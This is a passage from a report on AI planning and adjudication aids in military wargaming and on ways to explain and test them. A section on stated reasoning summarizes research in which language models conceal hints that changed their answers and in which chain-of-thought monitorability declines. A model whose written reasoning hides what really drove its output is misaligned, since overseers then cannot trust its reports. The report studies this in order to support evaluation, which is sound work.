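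These figures are out of date, because the tests used versions of GPT-4 that much stronger models have since replaced. The Army has continued to develop the system. According to DVIDS, the US military's public news service, COA-GPT took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Officers could now show the system what they wanted by drawing on a shared map. The Army still calls COA-GPT experimental, and the announcement gives no performance results. DVIDS also reports that researchers can easily swap components in and out, so the name "COA-GPT" in a game's log does not identify which model wrote a plan.

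Other units already use language models in planning. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that AI tools helped battalions in a US Army exercise finish their plans 72 hours early. They used the extra time to rehearse and improve their obstacles, and the defence held against three chemical attacks. This is a real benefit, but the account comes from someone in the unit and is more about the time saved than the quality of the options.

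A team using a language-model planner can keep a readable record of its inputs and outputs, including instructions, doctrine excerpts, drafts, human comments and simulation results. On the island, that record might show that the first draft used two frigates and that one was removed because of an officer's comment about fuel. It usually can't show why the model wrote about a northern convoy. The model produces its reply piece by piece, each piece influenced by the text before it, and doesn't keep a ranked list of unused plans. If the staff wants alternatives, it has to ask for several plans and keep them all.

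### Language models that adjudicate

Wargamers can also use a language model to determine what happens when Blue's plan meets Red's. In November 2025, 32 officer-students at the US Army Command and General Staff College used one this way in a game about an Indo-Pacific campaign. Instructors and students who had helped build the tool wrote the main account, *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, January 2026).

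At the start of each turn, the staff entered each unit's tasks and grid position in a spreadsheet. An operator passed this to an AI agent on Vantage, an Army data platform. The agent already had the scenario, joint doctrine, descriptions of enemy forces and tables of missile effects. It returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words that covered losses, new positions, fuel levels and intelligence discoveries. Officers spent about a minute checking the ruling, corrected it where necessary and began the next turn.

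The students completed nine turns in under three hours. DVIDS calls this a fivefold increase over the usual dice-driven game, in which players complete about two turns a day. Small Wars Journal reports that teams working by hand at the same time finished one or two turns. Neither account explains whether those teams had the same size, training or task, so the exercise was not a controlled experiment. The nine turns were the total for two staff groups. If the groups divided the turns, each played four or five, and the gain over a manual team was closer to double. But the reported turn length of 15 to 25 minutes would fit equally well if both groups played all nine turns together.

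More turns help if the rulings are sound. In the sixth turn, the agent identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supply had missed. A staff can confirm such a finding from its own consumption figures. The paper also reports that students using AI identified 40% more risks and branches than the other teams, but it does not describe how these were counted.

The percentages for combat losses are harder to check. In one example of the agent's output, Blue's surface ships suffer average losses of 25% in each engagement, with a standard deviation of 5%. The account describes "hundreds" of random iterations within each turn. But it lists the system's five components as the agent with its reference documents, the grid, the spreadsheet, the prepared prompts and a shared drive, and none of these is a simulation that could have run the iterations. The agent may have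 written and executed a small program, as many current models can, or it may have composed the figures as text, since a language model can write "standard deviation 5%" without running any iterations.

The missile tables partly explain the loss figures. They gave each shot a 10% to 38% chance of destroying its target, depending on the target, so four independent shots would have a 34% to 85% chance. To reproduce a loss figure, an analyst would need to know which row of the table the agent used, how many missiles it assumed and how many it allowed the defenders to intercept. Officers also raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated the size of missile salvos. The final percentages therefore depended on published tables, the model's assumptions and human corrections.

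An analyst can still check whether such a figure is plausible. If each of *n* ships has an independent 25% chance of being lost, the standard deviation of the share lost is √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*). This is 12.5 percentage points for a force of 12 ships and falls to 5 points only with about 75. Ships attacked by the same salvo tend to survive or sink together, which would normally widen the spread further. The agent may have measured losses differently, such as by including partial damage, but a sponsor who sees a narrow spread should ask how the agent calculated it.

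Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a second trial at the college, which tested how the wording of a prompt affects the ruling. The staff first gave the agent a detailed list of every friendly action, and the results consistently favoured the friendly side. When two agents later adjudicated the same course of action, the one that received only the main effort and key tasks gave results that the staff found far more realistic. The paper attributes this to too much detail restricting the model's reasoning. Alternatively, a long list of friendly actions, without an equally long list for the enemy, may have given the model more to say about friendly success.

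In one turn of that trial, a friendly battalion of three companies had to hold in place an enemy force of more than five. The agent left the battalion with 75% of its combat power and reduced the enemy to 40%, which the staff considered too optimistic. The agent attributed the result to strong support from aircraft and artillery, so the staff reran the turn with weaker support:

| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power remaining |
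|---|---|---|
| Fully available | Fully available | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The writers conclude that the agent's logic was sound and that the staff had wrongly assumed its supporting fire would have little effect. The result changed in the expected direction in each rerun, which is evidence that the amount of support influenced the ruling. The reruns do not show that 75% was correct, since all four figures could be too high. The article also reports no repeat of the turn with identical inputs, so readers cannot tell whether the difference between 65% and 70% reflects the artillery or ordinary variation in the model's replies.

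The trace of a game like this includes the spreadsheet, the prompts, the rulings and, if someone records them, the officers' corrections. In the November game, the conversation sometimes grew too long for the agent, and officers had to restore the context with a new prompt. An analyst would also need that prompt, because the agent's later rulings depended on what the officers included and left out.

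### Language models that operate combat models

A hybrid system uses a language model to handle the conversation and an established combat model to calculate the results. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland has developed one such system, GenWar, around the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), which the US military already uses to model weapons and battles. Normally, a human analyst writes a concept for how forces will behave, codes it into AFSIM and studies the output. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes an experiment in which a language model took over these tasks. In the team's test scenario, two Blue players faced one Red player, and a person or a language model could fill any of the three roles.

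A player now types or speaks an instruction, such as "attack here", and the language model turns it into a structured order in a database. AFSIM reads the order, moves the forces and calculates the results from its models of sensors and weapons. The language model then describes the outcome in ordinary language. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes this process as physics-based adjudication and promises "traceable decision modeling".

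This design resolves the question about the staff college's percentages, because a loss figure comes from a combat model that an analyst can rerun. But it adds a new source of error, the translation of a player's words into an order. Suppose Blue's player on the island types, "Hold the cargo ships until the frigate has cleared the channel." The model might translate this as "wait until the frigate reaches the far end of the channel". AFSIM would then send the cargo ships into any mines the frigate had missed, correctly simulating an order the player hadn't given. The player can catch the mistake if the screen shows the structured order before AFSIM executes it.

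A combat model also cannot supply Red's intentions. In GenWar, an AI agent may play Red's leader and decide, for instance, whether to fire on a supply ship. The sponsor then gets a carefully calculated result that depends on a much less certain judgement about what Red would do.

Kevin Mather, the head of the GenWar lab, does not claim that the AI players' decisions are optimal, according to Army Times. He speaks of "70% to 80% solutions" that are less thorough than a traditional modelling study but help people learn faster. The program manager, Kelly Diaz, says players could go back one turn and try a different move, while a digital log lets analysts trace the decisions afterwards. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at CSIS, supports such uses but thinks much depends on how well people document them, since most general-purpose models lack adequate testing on strategy.

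When Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced the GenWar lab, which it planned to open in 2026, it raised the prospect of running hundreds of games in a few days and looking for patterns in the results. At that rate nobody will read every game, so the software that summarises them will determine which options people see. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports that GenWar Sim can produce adjudication results within about a minute and that the lab's contributors are already delivering tools to users and collecting their comments, but it does not confirm that the lab has opened.

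A combat model can also support adjudication without a language model in between. For the Naval War College's Global 21 game, Compton and colleagues used a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard to help adjudicators determine which ships at sea each side could find and track. The tools stored data for later analysis, and human adjudicators could react to changes while the simulation ran. This required more computing equipment, specialist staff and space. A sponsor who wants a hybrid system with a usable trace should expect to need similar resources.

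In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose joining all these parts into one automated system for South Korea. A language model would extract the mission from a higher headquarters' order, and other models would combine sensor reports and doctrine to estimate where the enemy is. AI would then generate many friendly courses of action, test each against the enemy's most likely course of action and recommend the best. The proposed criteria include each plan's probability of success, expected damage and reliability.

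Park and colleagues propose this design but report no test of the whole system. They argue that current AI could generate all possible courses of action if it had good data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. On the island, "all possible" would include every sailing time for every vessel, so a real system would have to discard most options early. Testing plans only against the most likely enemy response would also favour plans that fail badly against the most dangerous one, and NATO wants staffs to test against both. The proposal requires the system to show how it derived each predicted outcome and in which phase a plan gained or lost its advantage. An aid that can show this for the winning plan could save the same information for the losing plans.

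### What each design keeps

A pruned option is one the system generated or considered but dropped before any player saw it. The designs prune options at different points, so a sponsor has to ask each supplier for different records.

| Design | Where options disappear | What an ordinary record contains | What the sponsor should ask the supplier to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a simulation | The rules exclude some changes in advance, and low scorers drop out in each round | The final plan and its score | Every plan tried, with its results, score and round of removal, plus the search rules and weights |
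| Reinforcement learning | The policy gradually stops choosing actions that earned little reward | The trained policy, reward totals and replays of some games | Copies of the policy from different stages of training, the reward table and action probabilities at key moments |
| Language model as planner | Each new draft replaces the last, and plans that the model never wrote leave no record | The approved plan and perhaps the conversation | All drafts and comments, several plans for each request, and the exact model and settings |
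| Language model as adjudicator | One ruling hides the others that the same prompt could have produced | The staff's moves and the written rulings | Repeat rulings on the same move, any calculations, all context prompts and the officers' corrections |
| Hybrid with a combat model | Players abandon turns when they rewind, and summaries leave out most of a large set of games | The log of play and the combat model's output | Each order as the player gave it and as the software translated it, the abandoned turns and the results of every game |

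## What the system's explanations can and cannot show

Even a complete trace does not show a player why the aid put the northern convoy first. Suppliers therefore add explanations, using several methods. Some change the inputs and measure how much the output changes. Others compare two options, approximate the aid with a simpler model, or ask the aid for its reasons. Each method addresses a narrower question than why the aid made its recommendation, so readers need to know which method produced an explanation.

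### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a score. Its best-known form is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. For an input *i*, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. There are *n* inputs, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the score the aid gives when it has only the inputs in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in score when *i* is added to S. The left-hand bracket weights the groups so that the result is the average of these changes over every order in which the inputs could be added.

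With two inputs, the formula reduces to the average of two differences. Suppose the aid scores the northern route out of 100, using a weather forecast and a report on Red's patrols:

- with neither input: 50
- with the forecast only: 60
- with the patrol report only: 70
- with both: 90

The forecast gets ½(60 − 50) + ½(90 − 70) = 15 points, and the patrol report gets ½(70 − 50) + ½(90 − 60) = 25. Together these account for the whole rise from 50 to 90. A player would see a bar chart with a longer bar for the patrol report than for the forecast.

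Most software can't leave out an input such as the forecast, so it substitutes a typical value, and the bars depend on which value it uses. A calm forecast is credited with more points if the substitute is a typical January gale than if it is the average for the whole year. The number of groups also doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. A more serious problem for a ranking is that the values explain one route's score, not why that route scored higher than another. If good weather added 15 points to both the northern and western routes, it did not help put the north ahead of the west.

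A saliency map shades the parts of a picture or chart that most affect the system's output. The software finds these parts by calculating how much the output would change if each part of the input changed very slightly. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a report for Dstl, shows a chess position in which the shading marks the pieces that affected a neural network's decision to move a bishop. The report also describes a variant that covers or blurs each part of the input in turn and records the effect.

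On the island, a map like this might highlight the area around one patrol ship in the northern approach. The player learns that the ship affected the output, but many such maps show only the strength of an effect and not its direction. The highlight could look the same whether the ship counted against the route or, perhaps because it is the slowest in Red's fleet, in the route's favour. A map based on very small changes can also mislead. If the ship is so far away that moving it 100 metres makes no difference, it won't be highlighted, even though moving it 20 kilometres might reverse the choice.

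### Removing an input

Ablation tests whether the system needs an input to reach its output by removing that input, running the system again and comparing the results. The player usually sees a graph of the win rate, or of the top-ranked option, with each input removed in turn.

This method could test the inference by Chance and colleagues that their Red agent had learned to protect its satellite ground station. The agent also earned a point for each Blue unit it destroyed, so gathering fighters in the south-west to shoot down the Blue aircraft sent against the station would bring reward even if the satellite was useless to Red. The developers could separate the two explanations by training a new agent without the satellite feed and checking whether its fighters still gathered there. Switching off the feed for the existing agent would be a weaker test, since the trained policy might still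 send fighters there.

The US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center has used ablation alongside other displays. It had trained Red agents to play a maritime wargame for COA analysis, work that Rinuado, Leonard and Morey (2024) continued in *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training*. Researchers there expected that leaders would want to understand the agents' decisions before relying on them. They asked stakeholders what they needed to see, then built prototype displays for a mission planner and for the person who trains an agent:

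- **Charts of training results** show whether the agent improved and when it stopped improving. They contain nothing about the reasons for a particular move.
- **Heat maps of the agent's paths** colour the areas where it spent most time. A planner can spot a favourite route at once, but totals over many games hide the order of events and the conditions in which the agent took each route.
- **Pictures of weight matrices** colour the numbers by which the neural network multiplies its inputs. A large number suggests a strong connection, but its effect depends on all the later layers, so this display suits a developer better than a planner.
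- **Ablation graphs** compare the agent's results with and without particular inputs, and come closest to testing a reason.

The researchers built these prototypes to collect comments. They are useful examples of what a supplier could provide, but they are not evidence that planners understood the agent better.

Ablation can mislead in two common ways. If either of two inputs is enough to produce the choice, removing either one alone changes nothing, and both may look unimportant. The aid can also treat a missing input as a real value. If an engineer deletes the forecast and the software records the wind speed as zero, the aid receives a forecast of perfect calm. The graph then shows the effect of good weather but is labeled as showing the effect of having no weather report.

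### Comparing the chosen option with another

When a naval officer asks why the aid chose the convoy, she often means "why the convoy and not the night runs?" A contrastive explanation answers that question. The software subtracts one option's score from the other's, part by part, or looks for the smallest change that would reverse their ranking. Goodman and colleagues describe a simple version for neural networks, in which the analyst changes the input so that a ship carries weapon B instead of weapon A, then checks whether the network chooses a different action.

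The earlier search example illustrates this. It scored each plan by tonnes landed minus a penalty for vessels lost. At a penalty of 30 tonnes per vessel, the convoy gains 40 points for landing more cargo and loses 24 because it loses 0.8 more vessels, so it scores 16 points higher. The screen might read: "The convoy ranks higher. It would rank lower if you valued a vessel at more than 50 tonnes." A commander can act on this explanation because the value of a vessel is a command judgement.

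The same ranking would also flip if the convoy's expected losses rose from 1.2 vessels to about 1.75. Software that displays only one reversal can therefore distract from a more likely one. The comparison also requires a well-developed version of both plans. If the search dropped the night runs in its first round, the aid is comparing a refined convoy plan with an early version of the night runs.

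For an RL agent, developers can make a similar comparison by splitting the reward. They train the agent to keep a separate estimate for each part of the reward it expects from an action, and the parts add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and each Q is the future reward of one kind, such as points for attacks or for time saved. A player sees one set of bars for "turn north" and another for "hold position", and can tell which kind of reward determined the choice.

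Even a breakdown of the final score can show what the agent was rewarded for. Suppose Red wins the coastal scenario of Chance and colleagues after 3,000 of the 10,800 steps, having made 2,000 moves and 40 attacks. Under their reward table, it earns 1,000 points for moves, 200 for attacks, 100 for the win and 7,800 for unused time. About 86% of the total comes from finishing early, so a Blue commander should hesitate to treat the agent's haste as a forecast of how a real enemy would behave.

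A bar chart that splits the agent's expected reward into components can show only what the designers put into the reward, so a loss that carries no penalty has no bar. The bars are also the agent's own estimates, which can be badly wrong in situations that rarely came up in training.

### Imitating the aid with simple rules

A surrogate is a small, readable model of the pattern the aid's choices usually follow. The analyst runs the aid on, say, 200 versions of the island problem, records each choice, and then fits a short set of rules that reproduces as many of those choices as possible. The player might see a rule such as "The aid sends the convoy north if the wind is below 25 knots and Red has at most one patrol ship there."

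Staff can ask for the surrogate's fidelity, which is the share of cases in which it agrees with the aid. Even a fidelity of 92%, or 184 of the 200 cases, may show little. If the aid chose north in 170 cases, a rule that always predicted north would score 85% without explaining anything. The 16 disagreements may also be the cases the staff most needs to understand, such as those in which Red has laid mines. An analyst can improve the match near the real case by fitting a surrogate to cases very close to it, but that surrogate will cover little else.

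Rules that describe one unit's behavior also leave out how that behavior depends on other units. For example, a frigate may hold its position because a second ship has not arrived. Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, which introduces a tool for explaining groups of RL agents, identifies cases where several agents must coordinate as especially hard to understand.

### Citing doctrine

A language-model aid can search a library of doctrine for passages that resemble the question, add them to the prompt and cite them in its answer. The player might see a recommendation to escort the cargo ships, followed by a paragraph number from a naval manual. The citation helps an officer check in the manual whether accepted doctrine supports the recommendation.

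A doctrine passage cited by the system may not match the system's description of it, or may state a general rule with an exception for mined waters. Doctrine also can't support a claim about this particular enemy, such as "Red will not fire on a supply ship." Even a correct, relevant citation does not show that the passage influenced the plan. The model may have recommended an escort because thousands of convoys in its training text had one, and cited the passage because the search had supplied it. An analyst can test this by deleting the passage and rerunning the request. If the system recommends the same escort, the passage was not necessary to the recommendation, although it may still be a good reason to accept it.

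### What a language model writes about its own reasons

Many current LLMs are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is the easiest explanation to read. But the model generates these steps in the same way as the rest of its text, so they are not guaranteed to include what determined the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model decided.

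Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure or arranging worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic extended the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1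 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Young's own experiment covered 12 publicly released models that anyone can run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For any given question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Young analysed the 10,276 cases in which a written hint had changed the model's answer to the wrong one it pointed to, and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

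These figures are higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1, tested in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and says the supplier may also have updated the model. The figures also depend on the choice of judge, since a second method of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint, which would make the models look less candid than they were.

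For a planning staff, the differences between hints matter more than the average. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key (79.4%). They acknowledged an expert's opinion in 53.9% of cases, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5%. Planning conversations often contain the last two kinds of cue. "The commander likes the convoy" resembles the expert's opinion, and a first draft still on the screen resembles the earlier answer. An aid may favour the convoy because of either cue but cite the weather as its reason.

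Models also mentioned the hint much more often in their reasoning text than in their final answers. By a rougher keyword count, they mentioned it in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and about 28.6% of final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Some products show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so a sponsor should ask whether the supplier can keep the full reasoning text.

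Asking a model directly does not reliably show whether its explanation left something out. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 leading models in December 2025 with hints that always pointed to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials, and telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. The 20.7% figure is not comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every question with a hint, including those where the model ignored it. When later asked whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta takes this to mean that they had seen the hints and left them out. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint only when asked.

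Mehta also told models in advance to report any hints. The models mentioned every hint in the main experiment, but in a separate test on questions without hints, they still reported one 68.2% of the time. Accuracy also fell by 15.9 percentage points. A facilitator who tells an aid to "list everything that influenced you" should therefore expect a longer list with some invented entries.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hints, although reasoning models generally did better than others. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposite questions and writes a different argument each time. An officer could test an aid for this by asking in one session whether the north is safer than the west, and in another whether the west is safer than the north.

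Influences can also come from inside the model. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' own values shaped their answers without the models disclosing it, and found unfaithful reasoning in every model tested. In a wargame, a model with a strong aversion to attacks on civilians might predict that Red will spare the supply ships, then justify the prediction with arguments about Red's ammunition. The paper leaves open the possibility that written reasoning is more faithful on hard problems, where a model may have to write down its real working to get the answer right.

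Evidence from inside models makes the problem look worse. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites experiments by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used detectors called probes to read a model's internal numbers. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a planted hint, and they did so as accurately as another language model that had read the whole text. A staff that buys an aid from a supplier will rarely have access to these internal numbers. Its tests will compare the aid's outputs with one another, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the criticism that such tests measure consistency rather than the model's inner workings.

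Unfaithful reasoning may still be useful if it helps a reader catch bad behaviour or mistakes, a property researchers call monitorability. According to *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. In one of its case studies, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as a monitor that read the reasoning, so the test did not show that the reasoning had helped. Similarly, officers who read an aid's reasons and spot its bad plans might have spotted them from the plans alone.

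In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI team including Pachocki (2026) expects the trend to continue. The team measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. It acknowledges that these are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but both can increase as developers build more capable models. A sponsor should therefore not assume that a newer model's explanations will be more reliable.

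### A test that anyone can run

A staff can test a stated reason without seeing inside the aid. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the principle: change the factors that the model called decisive, and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose the aid writes, "I chose the northern route because the weather there is better." The staff can proceed as follows:

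1. Save the full prompt, the model version, the settings and the stated reason.
2. Run the original prompt 20 times, each in a new session, and count how often the aid chooses north.
3. Swap the forecasts, so that the north now has gales and the west is calm. Change every mention of the weather and nothing else.
4. Write down the expected result. If weather decided the choice, most runs should now leave the north.
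5. Run the changed prompt 20 times in new sessions and count again.

The first 20 runs matter because the aid may give different recommendations for identical inputs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test, in which a second model reads the reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to a slightly different question. Even a perfect predictor can't be more accurate than the first model is consistent. In the island example, if the aid picks north in only 12 of 20 identical runs, explaining a single run can't make its choices predictable.

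Suppose the aid chooses north in 18 of 20 runs with the original forecast and in 6 of 20 after the swap. The weather almost certainly affects the choice, since a gap that wide would arise by chance about once in 4,000 tests. A fall from 18 to 15 is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. Some aids use fixed random settings and return the same answer every time, so repeating the run adds nothing. The staff should then vary the random settings or try 20 different forecasts, from calm to gale.

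If the choice does not move, the result counts against the stated reason. A route that owed its first place to better weather should lose it when the weather becomes worse. But the result is not proof that the aid ignored the weather, because another reason may have been enough to keep the north in front. The staff can look for one by changing a second factor, such as the gap in Red's northern patrols, on its own and together with the forecast. The results might look like this:

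| Better weather in the north | Gap in Red's northern patrols | Runs that chose north |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 17 of 20 |
| Yes | No | 16 of 20 |
| No | No | 3 of 20 |

Either reason, the weather or the patrol gap, is enough here. A staff that stopped after the second row would have called the weather explanation false, when it was incomplete. The Shapley formula, applied to these counts, attributes 7 of the 15 extra northern choices to the weather and 8 to the patrol gap, although removing either one alone changed almost nothing. A choice may also stay the same because the new forecast was too mild to matter, or because an old weather report remained in an annex.

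If changing the weather in the prompt changes the aid's choice, the result supports the stated reason but does not confirm every part of it. The gales might have counted against the north because they endanger the cargo ships, as the aid's explanation stated, or because they ground the aircraft that protect those ships. A model's choice can also change because the wording changed. To check for this, the staff can make a change that should not matter, such as renaming a frigate, and run the prompt another 20 times. If the choice changes as much as it did with the gales, the earlier result shows that the aid is unstable rather than sensitive to weather.

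Another option is to test the reasoning text directly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and checks whether the rest of the text follows them. If an analyst edits the aid's written reasoning to say that the north is mined, and the aid still sends the convoy there without correcting the error, the written steps were probably not controlling the decision. Most commercial products do not allow this, so changing the inputs is the more practical test.

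### Models simple enough to read

All these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the calculation. An inherently interpretable model avoids them because its calculation is short enough for a person to follow. It might be a weighted score with five terms, a list of rules or a small decision tree. If the aid ranks options by tonnes landed minus 30 tonnes per vessel lost, that formula is the reason for the ranking.

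The argument for using models with visible weights is strongest when a wrong ranking would have serious consequences and be hard to detect. An officer can dispute a weight before the game, and an analyst can repeat the sum afterwards. An explanation added to an opaque model can be wrong even when the model's ranking is right, or convincing when the ranking is wrong, so the staff has to check both the ranking and the explanation.

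A system can be readable without being correct. KILLCHAIN's target weights, for example, were easy to inspect but invented. A decision tree with 3,000 branches can be inspected in principle but is too large to read in practice. Even a short formula can depend on an opaque input, such as another model's estimate that Red has a 20% chance of firing on a supply ship.

The main drawback of simple models is that they can do less. No short formula can interpret an intelligence report or write a convoy plan, and someone must decide in advance which factors matter. Goodman and colleagues, whose report reviews systems that mastered Go and StarCraft with large neural networks, call explainability "desirable rather than essential" for wargame AI. That judgement is easier to accept for an AI opponent whose play people can watch than for an aid whose ranking goes into a sponsor's findings. A sponsor can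 measure how much performance a simple model gives up on a particular task by testing it and a more complex model on the same cases.

Developers can also combine the two kinds. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program, which ordinary software then runs. The program is a faithful account of how the software reached the answer, but the method does not work for open-ended questions that cannot be written as a program. The translation can also go wrong, as it can when GenWar turns a player's words into an order. On the island, a language model could propose options such as the decoy plan, a combat simulation could estimate tonnes and losses, and a formula on the wall could rank them. The formula would explain the ranking, but not how the language model came up with the options.

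### Options the aid did not choose

Most explanations concern the course of action the system recommends, but a sponsor may care just as much about the ones it rejects. Explanation methods differ in how much they can show about those alternatives.

| Method | What it can show about an option not chosen | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and saliency maps | Which inputs raised or lowered that option's score, if someone runs the method on it separately | Any option without a score |
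| Ablation | Whether another option takes first place when an input is missing | Options that the search rules exclude |
| Contrastive explanation | Why a named option ranked lower, and what would reverse the order | Options that nobody thinks to name |
| Reward splitting | Which parts of the expected reward favoured another action at a given moment | Whole alternative plans, which the policy does not list |
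| Surrogate model | The conditions in which the aid would probably choose differently | Rare cases, and options absent from the sample |
| Citation to doctrine | A published rule that counts against an option, if the aid cites one | Whether the aid considered the option at all |
| Language model's stated reasoning | Alternatives that the text mentions, with the reasons it gives against them | The real reasons, if the text is unfaithful, and options it never mentions |
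| Interpretable model | The exact score of every option it received, and why each one lost | Options that never reached it |

Every method in the table needs an option to analyze. If the aid pruned the decoy plan and kept no record of it, the staff can't ask for its Shapley values or compare it with the convoy. They also can't recover it by asking a language model afterwards what else it considered, because the reply is new text and may describe a western convoy that appears in none of the earlier drafts. The analyst should log that convoy as a new suggestion, not a pruned option, and record when the aid made it.

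## Testing the aid before the game

An explanation can be convincing but wrong, so a staff needs a reason to trust the aid that does not depend on its explanations. The best reason available is a record of how the aid performed on problems that experts could check. A sponsor can build that record before the game.

In *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*, Nagy (2022), an engineer at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, argues that commanders will act on an AI's record of success in testing when they would not act on an explanation. Nagy's example is Pearl Harbor. In 1941 American officials had plenty of information pointing to a Japanese attack, and someone had drawn the right conclusion from it, but leaders did not believe the warning enough to commit forces. Nagy thinks they might have listened to an algorithm that had already proved itself in wargames and equipment tests.

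Nobody can check that conjecture, and a persuasive record is useful only if it is accurate. In the process Nagy proposes, the algorithm plays Blue and Red and also adjudicates the games its reputation is based on, so the process is partly a self-assessment. A later stage compares the algorithm's data with live equipment tests, which would expose a wrong missile range but not a wrong guess about Red's intentions. A sponsor's test needs problems and scorers that are independent of both the aid and its supplier.

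The test has six steps:

1. Write down what makes a plan viable.
2. Build problems that contain faults the testers already know about.
3. Have experts score the plans without knowing who or what wrote them.
4. Give the aid identical prompts many times.
5. Change details that should make no difference.
6. Sort the failures by task and condition, to map where the aid is weak.

### Defining viability and planting faults

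The testers first turn "viable" into questions that two officers would answer the same way. For the island, they might ask whether the plan lands 400 tonnes before the stores run out on day 18, whether every ship has fuel for the voyage back, and whether the aircraft can use the runway in the forecast weather. They choose these questions before they see any output, because testers can be tempted to forgive a fault in a plan that looks clever.

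Testers also have to decide how to grade a plan that is nearly right. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes a US Air Force lieutenant who had just worked with several AI planning tools and called some of their output "about 80% solutions". Scorers would disagree on whether such a plan passes, so the test needs three grades: usable as written, usable after a few minutes' repair, and unusable. A staff with an hour to spare can work with many plans in the middle grade, but a staff that intends to adopt the top option unread needs a plan that is usable as written.

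The testers then write the problems. A good planted fault is one that a busy officer might also miss. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a fault of this kind from a 2025 Air Force trial, in which an AI tool matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. For the island scenario, the testers could write two versions of one problem, one in which the runway stays open all week and another in which a line in the weather annex forecasts fog on four of the six days set aside for the airlift. If the aid proposes the same six-day airlift in both, it has missed the fog.

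Some problems should contain no fault. Otherwise an aid that objects to everything will score highly. The models in Mehta's experiment made a similar error when they reported hints that were not there.

The wording of a problem can also give the answer away. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had one expert write each scenario, a second review it and a third check it. Specialists in AI evaluation also looked for phrases that might push a model towards a particular action. A sponsor can copy this with three officers who do not work for the supplier. The supplier should not see the problems until the test is over.

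### Scoring without knowing the author

The testers then collect plans for the same problems from the aid and from a human staff, rewrite them all in one format and shuffle them. Two experts independently score each plan, and a third expert settles disagreements. If the first two disagree on a third of the plans, the definition of viability is too loose and the testers should tighten it before continuing.

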